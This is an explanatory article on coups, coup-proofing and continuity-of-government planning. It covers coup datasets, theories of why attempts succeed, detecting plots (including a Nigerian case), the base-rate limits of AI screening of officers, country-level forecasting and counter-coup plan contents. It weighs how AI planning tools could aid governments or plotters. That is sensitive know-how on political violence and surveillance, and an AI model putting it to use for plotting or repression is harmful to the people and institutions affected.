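# AI in Coup-Proofing and Continuity-of-Government Planning

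## What coups, coup-proofing and continuity of government are

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting government. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the measures a government takes against coups. Many governments also prepare for lawful authority and essential functions to survive the loss of leaders or buildings, which officials call continuity of government. Both involve a good deal of planning, which includes imagining what could go wrong, deciding who would do what, and updating the plans as people change jobs. AI systems can now do much of this work for the human staff of a government or for plotters, and which side gains more is an open question.

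It is unclear whether governments or coup plotters would gain more from AI tools that draft plans. A government has the records, the money and the right to rehearse openly, but it already has planners, so such a tool may add little to what it could do before. Plotters risk exposure when they recruit a planner, who might inform on them, and software could take that person's place. They are often serving officers or officials, so they may also have accounts on the government's own systems. It is also unclear how much a better plan helps either side, since the outcome seems to depend largely on what other officers expect to happen.

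Uplift is the added chance of success that a tool gives its users. Nobody has measured the uplift AI provides in coups. Most research on coups predates today's AI tools, so claims about AI's effect on coups are usually inferences from separate findings about coups and about AI in similar tasks.

### Where the definitions draw the line

The most widely used definition of a coup comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The target must be the chief executive, which rules out a police mutiny over food rations in Nepal. The perpetrators must belong to the state apparatus. Idi Amin's fall in 1979 therefore does not count, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him, while Iran's 1953 coup does, because Iranians carried it out with CIA support. The act must be illegal and overt, but it need not be violent, and most coups are bloodless. Powell and Thyne count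 an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed by that rule, because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

In a self-coup, a leader who came to office lawfully seizes unlawful power. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate events, so the success rates below do not cover them. Self-coups still matter here because a leader who plans one already controls any tools the state has bought for its defence.

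"Incumbent" means whoever holds office, democratic or not. When soldiers attacked sites around Niger's capital on 29 August 2026, the incumbent they threatened was a junta that had taken power in a 2023 coup.

Coup-proofing keeps a particular incumbent in power, while continuity-of-government planning protects the office and its functions, whoever holds it. A dictator can be good at coup-proofing and still leave no lawful successor. One of the main tools of continuity planning is devolution, the planned transfer of an office's authority and duties to another team in another place. Continuity planning can conflict with coup-proofing because a deputy with the authority and staff to take over tomorrow is useful in a disaster, but may look like a threat to a leader who fears a coup.

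### How often coups happen and how often they succeed

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s; 12 coups succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966.

Other scholars count coups differently. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its own data with five other collections: Powell and Thyne's updated list and those of Marshall and Marshall, the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin. The success rates in the last column are calculated from the paper's counts.

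| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center (military coups) | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The lists differ more than their totals suggest. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others. They also require plotters to hold power for ten days. Still, "about half" is a fair summary of most of the lists.

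VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) gives Powell and Thyne's worldwide total up to 3 October 2023 as 492 attempts, 245 of them successful. The total up to 2010 was 457, which suggests roughly 35 more attempts in almost thirteen years, or fewer than three a year, though Powell and Thyne also revise earlier entries. Coups have since become more frequent in Africa. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) uses the same data and counts eleven coups there between 2020 and 2025, bringing the continent's total since 1950 to 111 successful coups and 112 other attempts. The Council on Foreign Relations also counts eleven successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020, including palace coups, with eight of the eleven in West Africa. Powell and Thyne have provisionally entered the August 2026 attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions to the whole list, so any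 exact world total will soon be out of date.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* is the broadest current register of coups, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies, the success rate is 54 per cent. Part of the register's growth comes from how coups are defined. Of the 94 events added in the 2025 update, 66 came from a review of cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

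The effectiveness of coup defences is hard to judge because data on failed conspiracies are unreliable. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments have reasons to invent them, such as to justify arrests. This is a sensible choice, but it means that their data don't include plots that a defence stopped early. The Cline Center does record conspiracies, but only those that came to light, and governments may have invented some of them. Nobody knows how many real plots coup-proofing has stopped, so there is no reliable baseline for testing whether an AI tool stops more.

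### What governments do about it

The standard list of coup-proofing measures comes from *Coup-proofing* (1999), by James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It identifies five policies that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used to make their governments hard to overthrow.

- **Special loyalties.** The ruler fills sensitive posts with people tied to him by family, tribe or sect, who would probably fall with him.
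- **Parallel forces.** The ruler builds a second military outside the regular army's chain of command. Saudi Arabia's National Guard and Iraq's Republican Guard are familiar examples. Setting such forces against the regular army is called counterbalancing, and the record of how well it works is mixed.
- **Internal security agencies.** Several agencies with overlapping duties watch the armed forces and one another, so that no single chief can hide a plot or run one unobserved.
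- **Expertise in the regular army.** The regime encourages professional and technical skill among its officers.
- **Money.** The regime funds the parallel forces and the security agencies well enough to keep them willing.

Encouraging military expertise seems at odds with coup-proofing, since a more capable army is also more dangerous. One plausible reason to do it is that officers who can rise through technical skill have less need of politics. Another is that a country with enemies needs a working army. Quinlivan points to this second problem, noting that resources used to protect the regime from its soldiers reduce the state's military power. A parallel force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to remove it, a risk scholars call the guardianship dilemma.

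AI is more relevant to some of these policies than others. Watching people and keeping agencies informed about one another involve records and reports, so software can do some of that work. A planning tool might also show a ruler which units could reach the palace first. It is much harder to see how software would make a ruler's relatives loyal or guardsmen content with their pay.

### Why officers join

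Quinlivan's list describes what rulers do before a coup. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines why, in the hours after a coup begins, some attempts succeed and others collapse. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing. He rejects the views of earlier writers, who tended to treat a coup as a small battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side.

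Suppose two colonels each command a regiment in the capital, and one would prefer the government to survive while the other would like it gone. Both would much rather end up on the same side than fight each other, because a split army means dead soldiers and perhaps civil war, and the losing side can expect prison or worse. Both will therefore stay loyal if each expects the other to, and both will join the coup if each expects the other to join, even though one of them would prefer the government to survive. Either result is stable once everyone expects it. Which one occurs depends on what the colonels believe, particularly about each other's beliefs.

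This explains why coups usually involve little fighting. Officers who conclude that their side is losing give up rather than sacrifice their men. It also explains why plotters so often try to seize radio and television stations. A broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each commander who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

Singh's evidence is a statistical study of every coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and detailed case studies of Ghana and the 1991 Soviet coup. He reports, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), that he spent 300 hours with participants in ten Ghanaian attempts and sees no reason to think that hostile public opinion makes military factions hesitate. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts that most of the officers told Singh their politics had little to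 do with the side they chose. The Soviet case is the hard test because the top commanders backed the coup and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the coup was already failing. The coup's leaders then doubted that their troops would obey and called off the assault on parliament.

Rank matters a great deal in this account. Singh sorts coups by whether their leaders come from the top of the army (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels) or the bottom (captains and below). By his calculation, almost 70 per cent of coups from the top succeed, and the success rate falls with rank. Generals command few soldiers directly, but they have contacts throughout the army, and an order from them looks normal. Albrecht and colleagues divide plotters by political position instead, and find a wider gap. "Elite officers", meaning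 ministers, service chiefs and junta members, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, compared with 29 per cent for officers outside the political elite.

There are good objections to Singh's theory. Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese militaries, points out that Singh's sample starts in 1950 and that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. In July 1944 the German plotters kept telling officers that the whole army was with them, but few believed it once they knew Hitler had survived. In February 1936 rebel officers in Tokyo had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Ideology and a civilian's word mattered a lot in both cases. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh cites to support his theory. Loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters,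 so it looks more like the attempt failed because of loyalty, despite good messaging. She also suspects that a regime's legitimacy may determine whether anyone believes the plotters' message.

These cases limit Singh's claim but don't refute it. A divine emperor's order is about as strong a public signal as an army can receive, and it worked partly because every officer knew how the others would react to it. Singh's advice about broadcasting is more dated. Orbach notes that in Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a major television station, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone.

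The August 2026 attempt in Niger fits more than one theory. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes the mutineers as young soldiers, the group with the poorest record. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television was off the air for just over an hour, the kind of evidence Singh's theory suggests looking for. But sources quoted in the same article also say that the presidential guard drove attackers back from the palace and retook an air base with Russian help, which sounds like a battle.

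### Why the success rate stays near half

Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that the success rate of coups is the wrong place to look for the effect of better defences, because plotters choose when to move and act only when their prospects justify the risk. In a simple version of the argument, let *V* be the value of success to the plotters, *C* the loss they would suffer if they failed, and *p* their chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *V*). If *V* and *C* are equal, the threshold is one half. A stronger defence makes plotters wait longer or give up, so attempts become rarer, but those that go ahead succeed about as often as before.

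The success rates by rank allow a rough test of this. If both groups act exactly at their threshold, a 29 per cent success rate implies that outsiders value victory about two and a half times as much as they fear defeat. A rate of 76 per cent implies that insiders fear defeat about three times as much as they value victory. That could be true, since a service chief has more to lose than a captain. But junior officers would also have a low success rate if they overrated their chances, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. The success rate also varies over time. In VOA's figures for Africa, it rose from 36 per cent in the 2000s to 64 per cent between 2020 and October 2023, although these rates are based on only 22 and 14 attempts.

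An AI tool that helped governments could reduce the number of coup attempts without changing the share that succeed. If a tool helped plotters instead, the first sign could be an increase in attempts.

### What AI planning tools can do

An AI planning tool is a system that drafts, compares, tests or updates plans for a human staff. In late 2026, most of these tools are built on large language models, the technology behind popular chatbots. A current model can read thousands of pages of a government's emergency plans and find where two plans assign the same battalion to different bridges. It can write several responses to a scenario, with timings and lists of who must approve what. It can also play the opponent in an exercise and revise the plan when a road closes or a minister resigns. Many models also work as agents, alone or in teams, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer with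 little supervision.

AI models can state wrong facts with confidence, and a plan built on an out-of-date duty roster is wrong however well it reads. No model can tell from documents whether a particular colonel will obey an order during a coup, and on Singh's account the outcome depends almost entirely on such decisions. Governments can also connect AI tools to classified records that outsiders can't access, but anyone can download some capable models and run them on private machines, where no company sees the requests.

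Other kinds of AI, such as software that searches communications for suspects and weapons that select their own targets, raise different problems from planning.

### Where a government can act

A government has three chances to stop a coup or limit the damage. It can act before the coup begins, by finding the plot or by making officers think it hopeless. The Cline Center's 281 recorded conspiracies belong to this stage. It can act during the attempt, by protecting the leadership, keeping forces loyal and convincing undecided commanders that the government will survive. And it can act after leaders are dead, captured or cut off, if the law already settles who takes over and that person has the means to be heard and obeyed.

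## Finding a plot before it starts

To overthrow a government, plotters need officers who will bring troops, someone who knows the buildings and someone to pay for it all, and every new recruit is another person who might talk. To stop a plot early, a government has to hear about it, decide whether the report is worth pursuing, check it, and then arrest people or break up the group some other way. AI can help with parts of this work, but how much it helps depends mainly on whether the government already has a suspect.

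### The alleged plot in Nigeria

In late September 2025, Nigerian security forces began arresting people over an alleged plot to kill President Bola Tinubu and install a military government. The case is unusually well documented because Premium Times' *Why I Planned Coup Against Tinubu* (2026) and the other reports in its series draw on about 7,424 pages of investigation records.

The alleged leader, Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, had been a suspect before. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he says the Defence Intelligence Agency held him overnight in 2023 on suspicion that politicians were using him to disrupt that year's elections. The agency searched his phone, found no evidence and released him with an apology. He also told investigators that he had started rallying officers for a takeover that year, but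 dropped the idea because he lacked money, equipment and people. He revived it after missing promotion for a second time in 2024.

According to Premium Times' *How the Coup to Topple, Kill Tinubu Was Uncovered and Foiled* (2026), the plot failed after an officer who knew about it contacted the army chief, Olufemi Oluyede, because he feared prosecution as an accessory to treason if he kept quiet. Around the same time, the State Security Service, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, gathered its own information about plotting officers, and its head briefed Oluyede. The two agreed on joint arrests.

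Ma'aji says that Oluyede phoned him on 29 September and told him to hurry over to discuss his promotion. He drove there "with very high morale". The chief of defence intelligence then arrived and asked him to come and collect a message. At the agency's headquarters, another officer began asking him about the plot. By February 2026 the authorities had arrested 40 people.

Accounts differ on who found the plot. PRNigeria's *How DHQ Operatives Foiled Bloody Coup Plot Targeting Nigeria's Top Leaders* (2025) credits the defence headquarters and its intelligence unit. Premium Times's sources say the heads of both heard about it only after the operation had begun, which is hard to reconcile with Ma'aji's account that the intelligence chief led him into custody. Everyone involved had a reason to claim credit. Tinubu replaced most of his military chiefs weeks later, and the German broadcaster DW quotes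 an official as saying that a plot like this normally means "a gap in intelligence".

The trials were still going on in August 2026. Six people face charges in a civilian court, and Premium Times (2026) reports that 36 serving personnel are before a court-martial. Several defendants say they did not make their statements voluntarily, so the civilian judge ordered a separate hearing on whether to admit the statements as evidence. Much of what the public knows about the plot, including Ma'aji's own story, comes from statements that suspects made in custody.

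### Where leads come from

Informers are probably the most important source, and the law can encourage them. Yakubu Mohammed (2026) reports in *30 witnesses to testify against suspected Nigerian coup plotters* that the charges in the Nigerian case include failure to disclose information. Fear of prosecution led one officer to speak up, but it doesn't work on everyone. Premium Times' *Coup Suspect Reveals His Alleged Drafting to Recruit Financiers and What Followed* reports that a retired naval captain told investigators he knew of the plot and repeatedly advised Ma'aji against it.

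The more people a plot recruits, the more likely it is to leak. If each recruit independently has a 5 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one of 20 informs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With 40 recruits it is 87 per cent. By the same rough estimate, replacing one of the 20, a human planner, with an AI planning tool lowers the risk only from 64 to 62 per cent, though the gain would be larger if the planner was the person most likely to talk. Software that replaced several people would lower the risk further, but it can't replace the officers who command troops.

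AI can help a government use informers' reports. A model could detect that two vague tips from different bases describe the same meeting, or that a tip contradicts a duty roster. But AI can't do much to make a frightened officer come forward.

Some dictatorships place political officers, who are loyalists, inside ordinary army units to watch for disloyalty. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studied dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts, though they are little use once an attempt is under way. Mozambique introduced them in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and Matthews counts more than 40 coup-free years since that failure. He measured how often coups happen, so his results can't separate the plots that political officers discovered from those that nobody dared to begin.

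A political officer hears complaints in the mess hall that never reach a database. Software could summarise hundreds of these officers' reports and show where complaints are growing, but officers would still have to write the reports. China's digital surveillance is among the most advanced in the world, but Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the Communist Party's control still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police.

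AI probably helps most with intercepted calls and messages. Agencies could always record more than their staff could listen to, especially in countries with many languages. Software can now transcribe and translate nearly all of the recordings, and analysts can search them by meaning instead of by keyword. This helps only if the plotters discuss the plot on a channel the agency can read.

Governments also get warnings from abroad. In September 2026 Equatorial Guinea announced that it had foiled a coup with Russian help. According to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement annonce avoir déjoué un coup d'État grâce à l'aide russe* (2026), Russian intelligence warned of a container of weapons on its way from a European country and, citing phone intercepts, linked it to a planned coup. The authorities seized the weapons in the port of Bata. In an operation that began in late June, they arrested associates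 of two leaders of CORED, an opposition coalition. CORED's leaders say the government invented the plot to discredit them.

Neither side's account is easy to check. A container of weapons is physical evidence, but it doesn't prove who ordered them or why, and Russia holds the intercepts. Russia also has a stake, with an estimated 100 to 300 personnel in the country who protect and train the presidential forces. Even if the government's story is true, the plot may not have been a coup in the usual sense, since the published account doesn't name any soldier or official among the plotters. If a foreign partner starts sorting its intercepts with AI, a small state could receive more warnings but would know even less about how the partner chose them.

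### Following up a suspect

Once a tip names someone, investigators know whose calls, payments and travel to look at. AI seems most useful at this stage. The 7,424-page Nigerian file contains bank records, encrypted chats, hotel receipts and dozens of statements. A small team might need weeks to read it. A current AI model can go through it in hours, build a timeline, list every payment between suspects and mark where two statements disagree, with page references so that a person can check.

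Somebody has to check a model's output, because it may misread a nickname in a chat or merge two men with the same surname, and a fluent summary can make thin evidence look solid. A model also can't analyse evidence that an agency doesn't have. When the Defence Intelligence Agency searched Ma'aji's phone in 2023, it had the right man, if the later allegations are true. Better software would have helped only if the phone held something to find, and by then he may have done little more than talk to people in person.

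Investigators must also decide when to stop watching and make arrests. Early arrests leave them with little evidence and may miss half the group, while waiting gives the plotters time to move. An AI planning tool could set out the risks of each choice and help schedule simultaneous arrests in several cities. But the decision depends on how close the plotters are to acting, which is usually what investigators know least about. The arrest itself may depend on simple human tricks, as it did with Ma'aji's promotion. Even then, by his account, one alleged accomplice was already on the run.

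### Screening a whole officer corps

The base rate, meaning the share of officers who are plotting, makes it hard for a government without a suspect to find plotters by running every officer's records through software.

In a hypothetical army, 20 of the 20,000 officers are plotting a coup. A screening tool flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other officers. It therefore flags 18 plotters and about 200 innocent officers, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged are plotting.

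A second piece of evidence can make the list much more reliable if its errors are independent of the tool's. Suppose investigators run a separate check on everyone on the list, again with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent error rate. About 16 plotters and 2 innocent officers would remain. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 999, and the tool and the second check each multiply them by 90 (the detection rate divided by the error rate), which brings them to about 8 to 1.

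| Evidence | Plotters flagged | Innocent officers flagged | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool alone | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Tool plus an independent check | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| Tool plus a check that repeats half of its mistakes | 16 | 100 | 14% |

The last row is a realistic worry. Suppose an officer has missed promotion twice, complains about it and often phones other unhappy officers. Software that reads personnel files would flag him, and so would software that reads phone records, but both flags would stem from the same disappointment. A hotel bill that places him at a secret meeting is much better evidence. In Nigeria, Premium Times's sources say that the informer and the State Security Service reached the army chief separately. If so, the two reports together were far stronger evidence than either alone, but if the agency got its information from the informer, they amounted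 to a single report.

The same tool gives very different results on named suspects. If an informer names ten officers and five of them are plotters, the tool should flag four or five of the plotters and almost certainly none of the other five.

The example makes screening look more accurate than it would usually be, because it assumes that a plot exists, and in most armies in most years there isn't one. If this army has a plot of 20 officers in one year out of ten and runs the screen annually, over the decade it will flag 18 plotters and about 2,000 innocent officers, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flags will be right.

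Developers also probably could not build a tool that accurate, or know if they had. They would need records of many past plotters, including some whom the security services missed. The Cline Center's 281 recorded conspiracies would be too few, even if all of them were real.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a broader case against predictive surveillance. Any such system needs a risk threshold above which it flags a person. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a reason to resent the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI will never remove it.

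Predicting plots with AI is difficult for three reasons. First, real plotters are rare, so most of the people flagged will be innocent. In a population of a million with ten real threats, a system that is 99 per cent accurate flags thousands of innocent people. Second, people adapt, such as by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. Third, officials distort what they report. They may hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. When officials use health codes this way, the central government can soon learn very little about health from them.

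The argument about rare events is weaker than it looks because it depends on the error rate. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic, but a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would not have this problem. Detection depends on whether the data contain anything that reliably separates plotters from everyone else, so adaptation and distorted reporting are the main objections.

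Plotters are easier to find in an officer corps than in a national population in some ways, and harder in others. Rarity is less of a problem because the invented army has one plotter per thousand officers, a hundred times the rate in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example. A counter-intelligence unit could quietly look into 200 false leads, but nobody could do the same with 10,000. Armies also keep good records of where each officer has served, who commanded him, when he missed promotion and which armouries he can enter.

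But these records mostly show grievance and opportunity, which are common. When Nigeria's military first explained the arrests, it cited "career stagnation and failure in promotion examinations", which must describe many officers who have never considered a coup. Officers may also adapt better than ordinary citizens, since they know how military security works and some of them run it.

Distorted reporting could be worse in a small group, too. A commander may play down anger in his own unit because it reflects badly on him. Another may denounce someone competing with him for a post. Where several security agencies compete for the ruler's favour, as Quinlivan describes, each has a reason to find plots the others missed.

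Wrongly flagging a colonel as a plotter is also more dangerous than wrongly flagging a civilian, because a civilian may respond by joining a protest, while a colonel has a regiment he could use against the government.

The dilemma still applies to an officer corps, but there are far fewer false alarms and each is more dangerous. A screening list might be a sensible way to choose which files a person reads first, but it would be a terrible basis for arrests. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect, and the arithmetic for officers supports this.

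### Plots that governments invent

Governments can also lie in an alert, and they may use the word "plot" for lawful politics. In 2021 Nigeria's secret police announced a plot against Tinubu's predecessor, Muhammadu Buhari. DW's *Plot to displace Nigeria's president exposed* (2021) reports that, according to the presidency, the plan involved holding conferences that would pass a vote of no confidence.

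Governments also deny plots. Nigeria's defence headquarters called the 2025 investigation routine and did not acknowledge a coup plot until 26 January 2026. By then, many Nigerians had dismissed the affair as a ruse, according to Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026).

AI could make invented plots more convincing. Generative models can produce fake messages and recordings, and a ruler can use a risk score as an official-looking reason to arrest someone he already wanted to remove. Outsiders can't test the score without seeing the evidence behind it, which governments are unlikely to publish. An open trial helps if the judge is free to throw out a forced confession.

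### What happens after an alert

A government that receives an alert about an officer can watch him, move him to a post without troops, or ask him what is wrong, all without arresting anyone. In his statement, Ma'aji urged the authorities to set up safe channels for complaints about pay and housing, which would bring in information and address a cause of plots. Some rulers respond much more harshly, by removing a whole group of officers or officials they distrust.

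Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that autocracies with more purges had a higher risk of a coup, even after accounting for economic growth, protests, past coups and military spending. Their data cover 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004 and include 134 coups. They argue that a purge frightens the survivors. An insider who thinks he could be next, whatever he does, may decide that a coup is safer.

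Rulers purge when they sense danger, so the danger could cause both the purge and the coup. Bove and Rivera tried to address this by looking at purges in earlier years. They found a statistically significant link between coups and purges two and three years before, but not one year before. That makes it less likely that the coups came first, but a threat can last for years, and a ruler who purges in response to it may still fall to it later.

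The data are also rough. The purge counts come from *New York Times* reports and include the jailing or execution of opponents outside the regime. The coup data cover only leaders who lost office, so they don't include coups that a purge prevented. Purges don't always backfire. Saddam Hussein executed most of his inner circle in 1979 and stayed in power until a foreign invasion in 2003.

The finding still matters for AI screening, because if a ruler arrested everyone on the invented army's list, more than nine in ten of the people purged would be innocent. The purge would look random to the other officers, and Bove and Rivera think fear of random punishment drives insiders to act. They also found that the estimated risk of a coup rises with the number of purges.

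A purge could also weaken plotters by making officers more afraid to find out who agrees with them. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) presents a statistical model that separates three influences on coups: what participants gain if they win, how strong the regime is, and how good their information is. Mass arrests might at the same time make officers keener to remove the leader, and which effect is stronger probably varies between armies. Quiet surveillance of a few real suspects would at least avoid giving innocent officers a new reason to join.

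### Forecasting coups by country

Statistical models can also estimate which countries are at risk of a coup, which is a much easier problem than finding plotters. In a leading example, *Political Fragility*, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) at the International Monetary Fund trained a machine-learning model on data from 192 countries between 1970 and 2019. Its 55 variables include growth, inflation, conflict, the age of the population and past coups.

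They then tested the model on 2020 to 2022, years not in its training data. Its AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.878, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model ranked nine of the ten countries that had coups in those years among the 25 most at risk, missing only Myanmar.

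The other 16 countries in the top 25 had no coup. Even so, 36 per cent of the countries on the list had one, while only 8 per cent of the officers on the invented army's list were plotting. The model's list has a higher share of true cases because about 5 per cent of countries had a coup in those three years, while only 0.1 per cent of the officers were plotting. The model isn't more accurate than the invented screen, which would have an AUC of about 0.945.

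For the same reason, a high AUC can mislead. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.95, but its model predicts political instability in general, which appears in 11 per cent of its observations. In the IMF's data, coups occurred in only 2.6 per cent of country-years from 1970 to 2019.

Models differ on which factors best predict a coup. The IMF's model links coups to weak growth and high inflation, especially in poor and badly governed countries. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, found that growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors on their own. The strongest predictor by far was the armed forces' existing influence over government. The students present their models as a way to choose which countries to examine more closely,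 and say the models can't predict when a coup will happen. The models also missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later, though neither was a typical military coup.

Human forecasters face the same uncertainty. In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* combined 95 people's forecasts for the following six months and put the chance at 28 per cent. Soldiers then took power in Madagascar. That doesn't make the forecast bad, since events with a 28 per cent chance should happen more than a quarter of the time, but it gave no reason to look at Madagascar in particular.

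A country forecast could help with screening by showing when a plot is more likely. Suppose a forecast identifies years in which the invented army has a one-in-four chance of containing a plot, up from one in ten. If the government screens only in those years, about 2 per cent of the officers it flags will be guilty, instead of just under 1 per cent. That is an improvement, but the share is still far too low to justify an arrest.

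These forecasts rely mostly on factors that change slowly, and a security chief can do little about a country's poverty or its history of coups. Cebotari and colleagues deliberately leave out immediate triggers, which they regard as close to random. Their example is the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard in July 2023, which reportedly set off the coup there. A government would need a source close to the people involved to learn of such a trigger in time.

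## Planning the response to an attempt under way

A government that misses the trigger has to respond after the coup has begun, often with some of its leaders out of reach and nobody sure which units have joined. A contingency plan settles as many questions as possible in advance, so that the staff on duty have fewer to argue about during the coup. Armies have tested AI on similar staff work, but no published trial has involved a coup, so any lessons for a counter-coup plan are inferred.

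### What a counter-coup plan contains

Governments rarely publish these plans, but their components can be found in accounts of past attempts. The Philippines has an unusually full record, with several coup attempts in the late 1980s and a mutiny in 2003.

A plan needs warning signs that put it into effect. Philstar's *Corpus on to coup plot since June* (2003) describes how the head of Philippine military intelligence, Victor Corpus, spent the weeks before the 2003 mutiny collating reports from units, analysing unauthorised troop movements and tracking a fake palace memo circulating among the plotters' recruits. One odd troop movement usually has an innocent explanation, such as an unannounced exercise, so it makes sense to respond in stages. A single sign might lead the duty officer to phone the unit, and two together might lead him to wake the defence minister. If the threshold is too low,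 staff will get used to false alarms and stop taking warnings seriously.

The plan also has to specify who may give orders. In November 1986 the Philippine chief of staff, General Fidel Ramos, exposed a plot to reduce President Corazon Aquino to a figurehead. According to Belinda Aquino's *The Philippines in 1987* (1987), he told every regional commander to obey "only those orders issued by myself or by duly authorized deputies". This rule excluded the chief suspect, the defence minister, whose orders a commander would normally take seriously. It works only if each commander knows who the deputies are and can tell whether a caller is one of them.

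A commander can authenticate an order by hanging up and calling back on a number he already has, asking for a code agreed beforehand, or waiting for a second official to confirm it. These checks take time, and a commander who has never practised them may skip them when he is frightened.

A response plan also lists the people to contact. In February 2006, according to one Philippine general's sworn account, the chief of staff learned that two officers planned to lead their men into a mass protest, and he called the major service commanders to his quarters at about 8:30 p.m. A fuller list would include the police, the telephone companies, the main broadcasters, important embassies, whoever can lawfully act if the president is missing, and the guard units, whose placement is a separate problem.

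The staff can write a short public statement in advance and decide who will read it, from where, and what to do if rebels hold that place. They also need to arrange for technicians, because a minister who arrives at an empty studio at night would be unable to broadcast without them. Aquino writes that rebel soldiers had this problem in January 1987, when they took over a television station in Metro Manila but could not broadcast because they had brought no technicians.

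Finally, the plan should specify when the emergency response ends. The 2003 mutiny lasted less than a day, but President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo kept a formal state of rebellion in force for about two weeks. Philstar's *State of rebellion lifted* (2003) reports that she ended it by saying "The threat has abated". Turkey's state of emergency after the 2016 coup attempt lasted two years. Setting an expiry date and naming the person who can extend it makes it harder for emergency powers to stay in force after the threat has passed.

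### How an AI tool would help the staff

Drafting the plan is the easy part of this work. A staff officer could give a model the constitution, the emergency laws, the chain of command and the last three versions of the plan, and have a readable draft within an hour. Lawyers and commanders would still have to review it line by line, but they would have a complete document to start from.

Checking for gaps is probably more valuable, because people who have worked on a plan for years stop noticing what it lacks. On 23 February 1981, Spanish civil guards stormed the lower house of parliament during a vote on a new prime minister and took the whole cabinet and nearly every deputy hostage. Anyone who compared the list of people entitled to give orders with their diaries could have spotted the danger of having so many of them in one place. A model can make that comparison every week for every official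 on the list. It can also flag that the plan assigns two people to ring the state broadcaster, or that it names a deputy but gives no way to verify his orders.

To test a plan, the staff can have a model generate scenarios and play the other people in them. In one scenario, the president might be abroad, the mobile network down, and the chief of staff not answering. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, predicts that AI will reduce the number of analysts needed to write a war game and make the exercise faster to run. A small staff could then run fifty scenarios in the time it now takes to prepare one.

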